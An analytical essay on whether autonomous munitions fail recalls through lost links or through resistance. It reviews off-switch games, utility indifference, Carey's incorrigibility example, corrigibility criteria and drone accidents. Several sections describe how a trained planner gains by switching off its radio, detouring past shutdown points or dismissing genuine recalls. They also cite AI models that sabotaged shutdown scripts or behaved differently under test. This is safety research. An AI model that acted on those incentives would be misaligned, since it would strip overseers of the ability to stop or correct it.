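Scharre's list of reasons why a system might start to perform badly includes malfunctions, software bugs, changes in the environment, hacking and human error, but not jamming or disobedience. The Department of Defense's directive does name jamming as a cause of failure. Scharre instead treats lost communications as a reason why the operator cannot correct a weapon that is already failing. For example, Harpy munitions may be impossible to recall in flight, which is a problem if they have started to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. A ceasefire is a different case, because a jammed munition still identifies its targets correctly and follows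 the instructions it has, and only its communications link has failed.

In a footnote, Scharre compares a weapon that has stopped responding to commands to a "mad guard dog", a comparison he credits to John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute. Such a weapon could disrupt an army's operations without firing a shot, because friendly troops would have to keep clear of it. They would have to do so whether the weapon had missed a recall order or was resisting one, but the two failures would need different remedies.

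Scharre had reason to pay little attention to resistance, since he was writing about software that does exactly what its programmers told it to do. He set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to new situations as people can, as a separate and possibly more serious danger. He even counted a readiness to ignore orders as a human strength. Soldiers who heard a radio order to attack their own side might dismiss it as an enemy trick, but an autonomous weapon would lack the judgement to do so. Engineers who built that judgement into a munition would also give it a way to reject a genuine recall.

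Scharre's measure of risk depends on the cause of a failure, though this isn't obvious at first. He defines damage potential as the harm a system could do before an operator corrects it, which depends on such things as the weapon's firepower, its reach and the delay before correction. The cause of the failure affects both that delay and the number of weapons involved, since, as Scharre warns, identical systems are likely to share the same software flaw.

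Suppose an army has a hundred drones in the air, each able to strike one target an hour, and it recalls them four hours before their authority to strike expires. If a jammer blocks the order to ten of the drones for an hour, those ten could make ten more strikes before it gets through. If all hundred share a learned tendency to resist recalls, and nothing else stops them, they could make four hundred more strikes before their authority expires. A risk assessment with a single entry for loss of control would have to average these two very different dangers.

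Five years later, Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, also used the umbrella term. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he says militaries should reduce the likelihood of unintended engagements and "loss of control of the system". His seventh principle requires commanders to investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants, and the possible causes it lists include faulty design, inadequate testing, operator error, malfunction, hacking and spoofing. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include an order that never arrived or a weapon that worked against one. Investigators using it would probably record the jammed munition under enemy action and the resisting one under design or testing. Those categories are reasonable starting points and more useful than the umbrella term.

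Work also describes a decision that centered on the command link. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American loitering munition, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because officials feared that the risk of attacking the wrong thing would grow with the area and length of the search. A data link would have let operators step in, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability. Framing the choice this way was sensible for a munition that matched what it saw against a stored library of targets, but if the munition could plan, officials would also have had to ask how it would respond to the orders it received.

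### Whether persistence grades into resistance

These writers use one name for different failures but don't claim that one leads to the other. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) does claim this, though about software agents rather than weapons. Designers want an agent to persist, because one that gives up at the first setback is useless for long tasks. But Chin argues that persistence "taken to its extremes" leads to resistance, because the agent comes to treat a shutdown order as another obstacle to get around.

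This account does not fit the jammed munition, which would carry on even if it had no ability to overcome obstacles. Training it to cope better with headwinds also would not make a jammer more likely to block a recall. So although the word "persistence" applies to both munitions, uninformed persistence is not a mild form of what the resisting munition does.

Chin means a trained habit of getting past obstacles, and here the claim is more plausible. Suppose engineers train a munition in simulation against headwinds, decoys and blocked routes, and award one point for each radar destroyed. If training never includes a recall, the controller gets no practice in treating one differently from a headwind. If training includes recalls but the score still counts only radars, it will reward the controller for defeating the recalls. Chin reports a similar suggestion from Palisade Research, which tests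 whether AI models resist shutdown. Training on mathematics and coding mainly rewards the right final answer, which may teach models to work around whatever is in the way, including instructions.

The engineers could, however, change the score so that destroying a radar after a genuine recall scores −1. With the same odds as in the earlier planner example, blocking the return routine is now worth 0.9 × 0.6 × (−1), or −0.54 points, and flying home is still worth zero, so the planner flies home. It still earns its full reward for beating headwinds and decoys. The penalty has to apply from the moment the unit sends the order, because if it applied only to orders received, the planner would again gain by switching off its radio. A controller can therefore persist against obstacles and still obey recalls if the score separates the two and the controller learns what the score rewards, though training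 does not guarantee that it will learn this.

Autonomous weapons are more likely to receive false recalls than most software agents are, because an enemy may send them, and the military wants the munition to persist despite them. Chin distinguishes obstacles an agent should overcome from those it should not, but a forged recall and a genuine one may differ only in the authentication code. If 95 of every 100 recalls in training are forgeries, a controller that ignores every recall will be right 95 times, so it may learn to ignore them all and never learn to check the code.

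Such a munition would disobey genuine recalls because it was trained to persist, but it would only be treating them as forgeries and flying on as before, so each would be a rejected update. To resist, it would also have to learn that some action against the order is beneficial. Chin's argument omits that step, which engineers can test for separately.

The experiments that Chin reviews support both sides. Some models sabotaged a shutdown script while others almost always let it run under the same conditions, and retraining cut one measure of misbehaviour from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. Resistance therefore does not seem to be an unavoidable result of competence. But Chin notes that Anthropic's researchers later found other kinds of misconduct in tests, and takes this as a sign that the underlying motive can reappear in another form. None of these experiments, as Chin describes them, varied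 how much practice a model had in overcoming obstacles.

Engineers could test Chin's claim directly by training several copies of a controller, giving each one harder obstacles than the last while keeping the recall training the same. If interference with recalls increased with obstacle difficulty, the claim would gain strong support. If the copies got better at handling obstacles without interfering more, overcoming obstacles and resisting recalls would look like separate dispositions, at least in that kind of controller.

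### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

A radar crew faces the same danger whether an incoming munition missed a recall order or resisted it. The operator often cannot tell which happened, and the first steps are the same in both cases. The unit should repeat the order on another channel, warn people in the area, and ask the other side to switch off its radars, since the munition homes in on their emissions. Waiting for a diagnosis would waste time, so a single emergency procedure makes sense. A commander deciding whether to launch also needs to know the chance that a recall will fail for any reason.

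That total is a poor guide to prevention. Suppose a test programme sends 1,000 recalls and 50 fail, 48 because the order did not arrive and two because the munition resisted. The programme buys better antennas and repeats the trial, and this time eight orders fail to arrive and two munitions resist. The overall failure rate has fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but resistance is as frequent as before, and its share of the failures has risen from 4 per cent to 20 per cent.

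The tests also have to differ. To measure missed orders, engineers fly the munition near a jammer and count the messages that get through. To look for resistance, they have to make sure the order arrives and then watch what the controller does. They also have to allow for the possibility that the controller, unlike radio equipment, behaves differently when it is being tested. Colijn and Podar raise this possibility for weapons, and Chin reports such behavior in some AI models.

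Some researchers already treat the two problems separately. Biyani and colleagues did so with their signature check, and Critch and Krueger do so by distinguishing shutdown procedures from corrigibility.

Blame is the other reason to separate the two problems. CNAS's principles hold people responsible for every use of force, but which people depends on what went wrong. If a jammer blocked the recall, investigators should question those who granted six hours of authority in an area where they expected jamming. If a standing order took priority over the recall, they should question whoever wrote the order. If the munition resisted, they should question the people who trained the controller and those who approved it for use. The officer who launched it may have had no way of knowing it would resist. One of the principles requires anyone who authorises such a weapon to have enough information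 about its expected performance, but an officer cannot weigh a tendency to resist that the tests missed, as they could a known risk of jamming.

If the official finding is only that the military lost control, a manufacturer can blame jamming for a munition that resisted a recall order, and a headquarters that planned its communications badly can blame a rogue machine.

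## What formal models prove about silence and about resistance

If a recall order never arrives, a more obedient munition will do no better than a less obedient one. This follows from the theory of distributed computing, which studies machines that cooperate by exchanging messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) starts from the fact that a machine's actions can depend only on its local information, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since. Two situations are indistinguishable to a machine if it has the same information in both.

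### Why a blocked order and no order look the same

In one version of the ceasefire case, the war goes on and the unit sends nothing. In another, the unit sends a recall order in hour two and the jammer blocks it. If the munition records the same radio noise, positions and radar emissions in both, its software has the same inputs and must produce the same output, so it will attack the radar in both versions or in neither.

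Letting the software choose at random does not help. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) restates a standard result that a machine that flips coins reaches a given decision with the same probability in any two runs it cannot tell apart. Suppose a munition turns for home after a long silence with probability x, whether or not it has been recalled. If the original order still stands, it wrongly abandons the mission with probability x, and if the unit has recalled it, it wrongly carries on with probability 1 − x. The two error rates add up to 1, so engineers can lower one only by raising the other.

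This argument holds whatever the software is trying to achieve. It applies to a scripted controller, a planner whose only goal is to destroy radars, and a planner whose goal is to do whatever its operators want. The result depends on the software's default action when it receives no message, which somebody has to choose before the flight.

The argument requires the munition's whole record to be the same, including what its other sensors pick up. A ceasefire may leave traces besides a radio message, such as artillery that has stopped firing, and a munition can also climb to look for a clearer signal. The planner's objective could therefore make a difference, because a planner that gave weight to a possible recall would use fuel to look for such evidence, while one whose only objective was to hit radars would not.

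### The two generals problem

The unit has a similar difficulty, since it does not know whether its order arrived. An acknowledgement from the munition would settle that, but the munition would then have no confirmation that the acknowledgement arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, or the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978.

In Halpern and Moses's telling, two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that B received it. B sends an acknowledgement, but knows that A will not attack unless it arrives, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement.

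No number of messages can make a joint attack by the two generals certain. If some exchange could, there would be a shortest one. The general who sends its last message cannot know whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must also attack whether or not the message arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which is a contradiction. *Common knowledge revisited* states that any protocol that never lets one general attack alone guarantees that neither ever attacks.

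The generals fail even though they want the same thing. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes them as a team with identical interests, playing against an environment that determines which messages get through.

A recall order can run into the same problem. Suppose the unit wants to send medics into the target area only if the munition has stood down, and wants the munition to stand down only if the medics are going in, because the radar is otherwise too dangerous to leave alone. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee both conditions. But if the unit insists only on the medics' safety, one acknowledgement is enough. The munition stands down as soon as it receives the order and sends the acknowledgement, and the medics wait for it before going in. If the acknowledgement is lost, the munition has stood down for nothing, but the medics are still safe.

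Generals who accept some risk can do better by using a randomised algorithm. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse one by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that runs for R rounds of messages. One side randomly picks a secret number k between 1 and R and attaches it to its messages. Each side tracks its level, which is 1 once it has heard from the other side, 2 once it knows the other side has reached level 1, and so on. A side attacks only if it knows k and its level is at least k. One side attacks alone only if its level is exactly k and the other's is k − 1, which happens with probability at most 1/R.

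Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 1/R in R rounds against an adversary who may destroy any messages. Reducing the risk to one in a thousand would therefore take at least a thousand rounds. If at least one message must get through in every round, however, their proven lower bound on the risk shrinks by a factor of about three with each extra round. Ordinary interference is easier still to overcome. If ten copies of a recall order are sent and each independently has an even chance of arriving, all ten will fail only about once in a thousand attempts, although a jammer that blocks the channel completely would stop them all.

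### How long a munition should continue without contact

Someone still has to choose the default, and a simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let λ be the revocation rate, the chance per hour that the unit cancels an order that still stands. If the rate is constant, the order still stands t hours after the last contact with probability e^(−λt). Let B be the benefit of a strike if the order stands, and H the harm if it does not. Assume for now that no message can arrive, so that silence carries no information. The expected gain from a strike at time t is

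B · e^(−λt) − H · (1 − e^(−λt)).

This is positive as long as e^(λt) is less than 1 + B/H. Taking logarithms, the munition should continue while

t < (1/λ) · ln(1 + B/H).

With λ = 0.02 per hour, B = 1 and H = 10, the limit is 50 × ln 1.1, or about 4.8 hours. By then there is a 9 per cent chance that the unit has cancelled the order. Because the harm is ten times the benefit, that chance of harm offsets the 91 per cent chance of benefit.

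These numbers are invented. In the ceasefire case, they imply that if the munition has been out of contact since launch, the chance of a cancellation by hour four is 8 per cent, and a strike still has a positive expected value of about 0.15. Attacking the radar was therefore reasonable on the available information, even though it broke the ceasefire. On these values, the unit's mistake was to grant six hours of authority, because a strike in the last hour and a quarter would do more harm than good on average.

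The limit depends heavily on the inputs. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the limit falls to half an hour. If peace talks raise the revocation rate to 0.1 per hour and the harm stays at 10 times the benefit, the limit falls to just under an hour. When H is much larger than B, the limit is close to B/(λH), so doubling either the harm or the revocation rate roughly halves it.

The munition's objectives affect the limit only if a planner sets its own limit, not if engineers load the limit before launch. A planner that assigns no weight to the harm has H = 0 and therefore never reaches a limit.

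The weakest assumption is that the revocation rate is constant. Governments often announce when a ceasefire will begin, and the chance of a cancellation jumps at that hour. B and H also change during a flight, as civilians return or a target moves. An expiry puts this kind of limit into practice by ending authority after a set time unless somebody renews it, but the formula cannot supply the values.

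### When silence is evidence that the order stands

If the link works, hearing nothing is informative, because a recall would probably have arrived. Let p be the chance that the unit has cancelled the order by now, before taking the silence into account, and let q be the chance that a recall would have got through. The munition is certain to hear no recall if the order stands, and hears none with probability 1 − q if the unit has cancelled it. Bayes' rule then gives

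P(revoked | silence) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

With this probability included, the time limit in the earlier calculation becomes (1/λ) · ln(1 + B/(H(1 − q))), because the harm H is now multiplied by 1 − q, the chance that a recall fails to arrive. The table keeps the same values for λ, B and H.

| Chance that a recall gets through (q) | Chance that the order is revoked, after 4.8 hours of silence | Time limit |
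|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 4.8 hours |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 9.1 hours |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 35 hours |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 120 hours |

Jamming removes this evidence, because if no message can get through, q is zero and the formula returns p. Silence from before the jamming still counts, so a munition that detects jamming should start its 4.8-hour clock at about the time the jamming began.

Undetected jamming is more dangerous, and so is a dead receiver. By hour six of a fully jammed flight, the true chance of a cancellation is 11 per cent and a strike does more harm than good on average. Software still set to q = 0.9 will calculate the chance as 1.3 per cent and attack. Human error also lowers q. If staff at headquarters forget to send one recall in five, q cannot exceed 0.8 however good the radio is.

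### Why a planner would pay to avoid a recall

A planner that has received and understood a recall order has the information it needs, so its response depends on how it values the outcomes. Soares and colleagues modelled a machine that acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The machine scores outcomes one way if they leave the button alone and another way if they press it. The researchers proved that if the score for shutting down is too low, the machine will accept some loss to make a press less likely.

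The munition that could switch off its radio shows how. With a 30 per cent chance of a recall, switching off was worth the mission's full 0.6 points and leaving the radio on was worth 0.42. Suppose switching off now costs 0.1 points, because the munition loses target data from the unit. It is then worth 0.5, so the planner still does it. In general, interference pays when

δ(v − c) > s · χ.

Here δ is how much the action reduces the chance of a recall, v is the value of the mission minus χ, and c is the value of returning. On the right, s is the chance that no recall would come if the munition did nothing, and χ is the value lost by taking the action. For the munition, the left side is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the right side is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

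Engineers could remove the incentive by awarding more than about 0.27 points for an ordered return. But Soares and colleagues also proved that if the reward for shutting down is too high, the machine will accept a loss to cause a shutdown. If an ordered return earned 1 point, the munition could gain by flying erratically until the unit recalled it.

A reward of 0.6 points, equal to the value of the mission, would avoid both problems. This is *utility indifference*, in which designers compensate a machine for whatever it loses when someone stops it. But before anyone presses the button, an indifferent machine acts as though nobody ever will. Soares and colleagues proved that it will therefore sacrifice any amount of its ability to shut down for any gain in its ordinary work, however small.

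An indifferent munition will take a route behind a ridge, where no recall can reach it, if that route saves even a little fuel. By the interference test this is not resistance, since the munition would choose the same route if recalls were impossible. The recall order still fails to arrive, so the designers have eliminated active resistance but made uninformed persistence more likely.

Indifference may not even remove resistance completely. Soares and colleagues describe a machine that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The machine gains by building an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, because it counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed when it calculates its expected score. For the same reason, it would dismantle a device that pressed the button on heads.

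*Human Control* reviews a later variant, causal indifference, which does give a machine reason to stay ready for a shutdown order, but not to keep the human properly informed. A badly informed human may never send the recall.

### Which corrigibility criteria cover a broken link

Soares and colleagues listed four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. They had in mind a machine with a shutdown button, but the requirements also apply to a munition if its radio link counts as part of its safety equipment.

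| Criterion | What it asks of the munition | Does it help with a missing recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter or turn off the system | Turn for home when the order arrives | Only if assisting includes trying to stay in contact |
| Do not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers | Send no false report of a steering fault | Little, though honest reports show the unit where a problem lies |
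| Tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | Climb to regain the signal, or report that the receiver hears only noise | Yes |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system, including any new subsystems | Keep the radio on, and pass targets only to munitions that the unit can recall | Yes, when the munition's own choices would break contact |

The repair criterion matters most for missing updates. A munition whose receiver is jammed but whose transmitter works could signal to the unit that it is not receiving messages, and the unit could then try another channel or warn people near the radar. If the jamming blocks both directions, the munition can satisfy the criterion by attempting to send that signal and still miss the recall.

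When Soares and colleagues turned their criteria into formal requirements, they left out repair. The five requirements are that the machine shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent a press, has no incentive to cause one, builds other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. In their model the machine always observes whether anyone has pressed the button, so a proof that a design meets all five requirements would not show how it behaves when jamming blocks the signal.

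Sources disagree about how close anyone has come to such a proof. The online post *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this* describes a 2019 paper that proves, under stated boundary conditions, that an agent meets six requirements, five of them from Soares and colleagues. *Human Control* concluded in 2023 that no algorithm had yet given systems an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

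*Human Control* acknowledges that following instructions requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. For such cases it defines *shutdown alignment*. A shutdown-aligned system stops whenever stopping would be better given what the human knows, whether or not the human asks. This is little use for a jammed munition, because news of the ceasefire has reached the unit but not the munition. If the munition's sensors show no trace of the ceasefire, it must stop every time it loses contact to guarantee that it stops when it should.

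### Deference from uncertainty, and a programmer's sign error

A machine might also accept a stop order because it is unsure what its operator wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot values whatever the human values, but is unsure whether the action is good. Suppose it estimates a 95 per cent chance that a strike is worth 1 point and a 5 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45 points. Waiting is worth 0.95, because a rational human who knows the strike's value will stop it only if it is bad, so the robot gains by not disabling its off switch. If the robot is certain of the strike's value, it gains nothing by waiting, and if it also expects the human to make mistakes, it does better to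 act alone. Waiting also gains it nothing when the stop is unrelated to the merits of the action, as when lightning disables the robot.

The result depends on the robot having an accurate model of the human's aims, apart from the uncertainty built into it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the model is inaccurate. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a theory of machines that learn people's goals by observing them. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50.

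One robot in ten has a programming error, a plus sign in place of the minus, and calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. It therefore prefers the risky option whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ changes its choice. If the human orders a shutdown partway through, it carries on. The error and the bad value of θ coincide in one game in twenty, and the human then loses 50 points, which averages to 2.5 points per game. Since no game can earn more than 2 points, the human loses on average whatever strategy they use.

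The error would be just as harmful in a munition if θ = 1 meant a ceasefire was in force. The recall order would give the munition correct information about the ceasefire, but the faulty software would then rate the strike more highly than before.

Carey next made the robot obey shutdown orders automatically. The human could then order the safe option, and order a shutdown if the robot took the risky one, for an average gain of 0.9 points. But when Carey added a detour around the only point where a shutdown was possible, the faulty robot took it. The same sign error that had produced an outranked update without the automatic stop now produced an avoided update.

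A robot can also pass a check on its understanding and still be wrong. One proposed safeguard has the robot follow instructions for a trial period, then lets it act independently only if it predicted those instructions accurately. Carey imagines a robot whose software stores two different actions as one. It predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial, but afterwards it always performs the wrong one of the two actions. If the right one was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

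Carey chose the one-in-ten error rate as an illustration, so the example proves that deference can fail in this way, but not how often it would. Carey concludes that a stop order should work even if the rest of the software has errors, and favours using a small, separately verified module to carry it out.

### When each side knows something the other does not

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states another assumption of the original game, that the human knows what the action is worth. In the field, the unit may know about a ceasefire while only the munition can see a bus parked beside the radar. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues studied games in which both sides have private information. They found that a robot may do best to bypass its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same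 outcome.

In the main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a value of zero.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

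If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. The average over all four combinations is 1 point. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the pair scores 3, −1 and 5 in three of the combinations and avoids the −5 in the fourth, which raises the average to 1.75. Part of the benefit is that a user who receives a request now knows the code is modern.

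Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant should always ask if the user can see only the first digit of the version number, but should ask about only one of the two types of code if the user can see the whole number. Letting the assistant send a message first can also reduce how often it asks, unless the message can convey everything it has observed.

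For recall orders, this means that a munition with exactly the same goals as its unit could still gain by bypassing its off switch if it had information the unit lacked. Better sensors for the unit would not necessarily remove this incentive, but a complete report from the munition would. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how often such cases occur outside their constructed examples. Their game also lasts one round, gives both sides the same payoffs and puts no penalty on asking. They add that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so people may not want the policy that maximises it.

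### Adding an unreliable link to the off-switch game

All of these games assume that the human's decision reaches the machine. In the earlier strike example, acting at once was worth 0.45 points and waiting for a reliable answer was worth 0.95. If the answer arrives only with probability q, and the robot must stand down when no answer arrives, waiting is worth 0.95q, which is less than 0.45 once q falls below about 0.47. So if only three in ten answers get through, a robot whose only goals are its operator's will act without asking.

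If the rule instead lets the robot proceed when it receives no answer, asking is worth 0.95q + 0.45(1 − q), which is never less than 0.45. The robot therefore has no reason to skip asking, and on the same link the operator can stop three bad strikes in ten. The stricter rule protects better against a lost veto, but it leaves the operator with no veto at all if the robot can bypass it. If separate hardware blocks every strike until an answer arrives, asking is worth 0.285 points and not asking is worth nothing, so the robot asks.

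## What accidents and wartime cases show

After a real failure, investigators have to use wreckage, testimony and any surviving logs to work out whether an order arrived, whereas in a formal model the analyst decides this. The table sorts six cases, three involving people and three involving drones, by what happened to the message.

| Case | What became of the message | Standing instruction or default | What ended it |
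|---|---|---|---|
| CSS *Shenandoah*, Confederate warship, 1865 | Never arrived | Raid American shipping | News from a passing ship |
| Hiroo Onoda, Japanese officer, 1945–74 | Arrived, but he rejected it as forged | Keep fighting and do not surrender | His former commander read him an order |
| U-853, German submarine, 1945 | Unknown | Attack enemy shipping | American forces sank it |
| MQ-9 Reaper, armed drone, 2009 | Crew's commands did not get through | Circle, then return to base | A missile, then a deliberate crash |
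| MQ-8B Fire Scout, drone helicopter, 2010 | Crew's commands did not get through | Return to base | Contact through a second ground station |
| Global Hawk, surveillance drone, 1999 | Came from another team, and the aircraft accepted it | End the flight on a termination signal | The crash itself |

### People who kept fighting after the war

In June 1865 the CSS *Shenandoah* was hunting American whaling ships in the Bering Sea, more than two months after General Robert E. Lee had surrendered his army in Virginia. Its captain, James Waddell, captured more than twenty ships in one week. That month James Bulloch, the Confederate navy's agent in Britain, wrote an order ending the cruise, and the British government agreed to forward copies to ports in the Pacific. The ship did not stop at any of those ports, so the order never reached it.

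Waddell learned part of the news from newspapers on a captured ship. They reported Lee's surrender but also printed a proclamation by Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, that the war would continue. Waddell carried on until 2 August, when he met a British merchant ship that had recently left San Francisco and its crew told him that the Confederacy had collapsed. He stowed his guns below deck and sailed for Liverpool, where he surrendered on 6 November.

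Waddell's case is one of uninformed persistence, and the evidence for this is unusually good because he stopped as soon as he believed the news. He never saw Bulloch's order, but acted on a report from strangers, which he could weigh against what he already knew. A munition that acts only on authenticated messages could not do that. If its headquarters had fallen and nobody remained to sign a recall order, it would not stop, however reliable the news from other sources.

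What Waddell did next is less relevant to machines. He and his crew avoided the US Navy for three months after they had stopped fighting, because they feared that an American court would try them as pirates. That motive does not apply to a disarmed munition, which cannot be put on trial. Avoiding the US Navy was also not resistance to a recall, because the Navy never had the authority to give Waddell orders.

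Hiroo Onoda, by contrast, received many notices that his war was over. The Japanese army sent him to Lubang Island in the Philippines in December 1944 to fight as a guerrilla, with orders not to surrender. From late 1945 he and three companions found leaflets announcing that Japan had surrendered, one of them printed with an order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita. They studied the leaflets and decided that the enemy had forged them. Aircraft later dropped letters and photographs from their families, which the men also dismissed. One companion gave himself up in 1950, and the other two died in gunfights in 1954 and 1972.

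In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda, who said he would stop fighting only if a superior officer ordered him to. The Japanese government traced his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi. In March Taniguchi flew to Lubang and read out an order relieving Onoda of his duties, and Onoda stopped fighting.

Onoda rejected every leaflet, much as a weapon might reject an update it could not authenticate. His suspicion was reasonable at first, since armies do drop false leaflets, but it meant that very few living people could convince him. Had Taniguchi died in the war, there might have been no way to recall Onoda. A munition that can be recalled only with one key, held by one headquarters, has the same weakness.

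Onoda also hid from search parties that came to tell him about the surrender. He took the searchers for enemy troops, so he was presumably not hiding to avoid the news. His motives are harder to judge than a machine's would be. If the leaflets were true, he and his companions had killed islanders after the war ended, which gave him a reason to want the leaflets to be false. A separate circuit that checks a code has no such motive. A planner might acquire one if engineers let it judge the messages it receives and scored it only on the mission, because it would then score higher by judging genuine recalls suspicious.

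The third human case is unexplained. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler as head of state, ordered German submarines to stop attacking. The next day U-853 torpedoed the coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island, killing 12 people. American forces sank the submarine on 6 May, killing all 55 men aboard, so nobody knows whether the order had reached them.

The submarine may have been too deep to pick up the broadcast, or its commander may have read the order and attacked anyway. Submarines in enemy waters had good reason not to acknowledge messages, because a transmission could give away their position. Historians know when Dönitz sent the order and when the submarine attacked, but those times don't show whether the commander had read the order. An investigator would face the same problem with a munition that kept radio silence and then destroyed itself on its target.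 Deliberate disobedience, however, is a possible explanation only for a machine that can plan, because a scripted controller cannot decide to make one last attack.

### Drones that lost contact with their crews

American accident records cover far more cases, though mostly of remotely piloted aircraft. The Washington Post's *War zones*, which drew on more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records, identified 418 major crashes of US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. In more than a quarter of the accidents the newspaper examined, the crew lost a link around the time of the crash. That figure probably overstates how often a lost link caused the crash. A drone can lose its satellite connection by banking too sharply or dropping too fast, so in some cases the link may have failed because the aircraft was already in trouble.

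Most breaks in the link last a few seconds and do no harm, and the lost-link routine described earlier is meant to cover the longer ones. One Predator pilot testified that after three to five minutes he would begin to feel that "the plane just stopped talking to us". The crews of two other Predators, which crashed in 2008 and 2009, told investigators that their aircraft had been "possessed". Nothing suggests that either aircraft had software capable of resisting a command. Crews evidently use this kind of language when a machine stops responding, so there is reason for caution when an operator reports that a weapon refused an order.

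An accident in July 2008 came close to being a controlled experiment. A ground station flying three Predators over Afghanistan lost power, which cut off all three aircraft, each the same model, at the same moment. When power returned several minutes later, two were circling as programmed and the third had disappeared. All three had missed any commands their pilots would have sent, but they differed in what they did without instructions.

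Another Predator failed in a similar way in August 2017, after taking off from Incirlik in Turkey. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports that investigators blamed the crash on the loss of the aircraft's satellite link. The aircraft did not begin the emergency route stored for a lost link.

In September 2009, a crew lost control of an armed Reaper during a combat mission, and the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, according to the U.S. Air Force's short official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The statement does not give the cause or say how long the crew was without control. An Air Force spokesman told Smithsonian magazine, in *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that commanders ordered the attack on the aircraft only after trying every way of regaining control.

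Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) relays a fuller account from the New York Times, based on military documents that WikiLeaks disclosed. A fighter from Bagram airfield hit the Reaper's engine with a missile before the drone could reach Tajikistan. At the last minute, the controller regained control and deliberately steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside.

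The final minute is the most useful for diagnosis. Once the crew could reach the Reaper again, it accepted commands that led to its own destruction, which is roughly what the arrival test requires. The missile strike does not help with diagnosis, because it would have ended the flight of a resisting aircraft just as well. The cause of the original loss remains uncertain. Drone Wars' list of drone crashes records this one as a lost link, but the entry relies on a press report rather than an Air Force investigation.

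Still, a lost link alone would not have sent the aircraft towards Tajikistan, since a Reaper without a link should circle and then fly back to base. At least two things therefore seem to have failed: the link and the default response to losing it.

### The Fire Scout and the command that arrived at the wrong moment

The Fire Scout lost contact with its crew on 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal (2010), the aircraft should have returned to base but instead flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman told CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that the crew brought it back about 20 minutes after losing contact, and that it had been some 40 miles from the capital. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives the time between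 losing contact and bringing it back as roughly 30 minutes.

Admiral James Winnefeld, who was responsible for defending North American airspace, watched from an operations centre. In CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*, he describes debating whether to let the helicopter cross the capital region, hope that it ran out of fuel over a farmer's field, or shoot it down. Fighters were about to take off when the Navy crew regained control by switching to another ground station.

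The cause was a fault in the helicopter's default response to a lost link. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which relies on reporting by Aviation Week, quotes an admiral who blamed a "software logic flaw". It adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and that the software then abandoned the routine and kept the helicopter on course.

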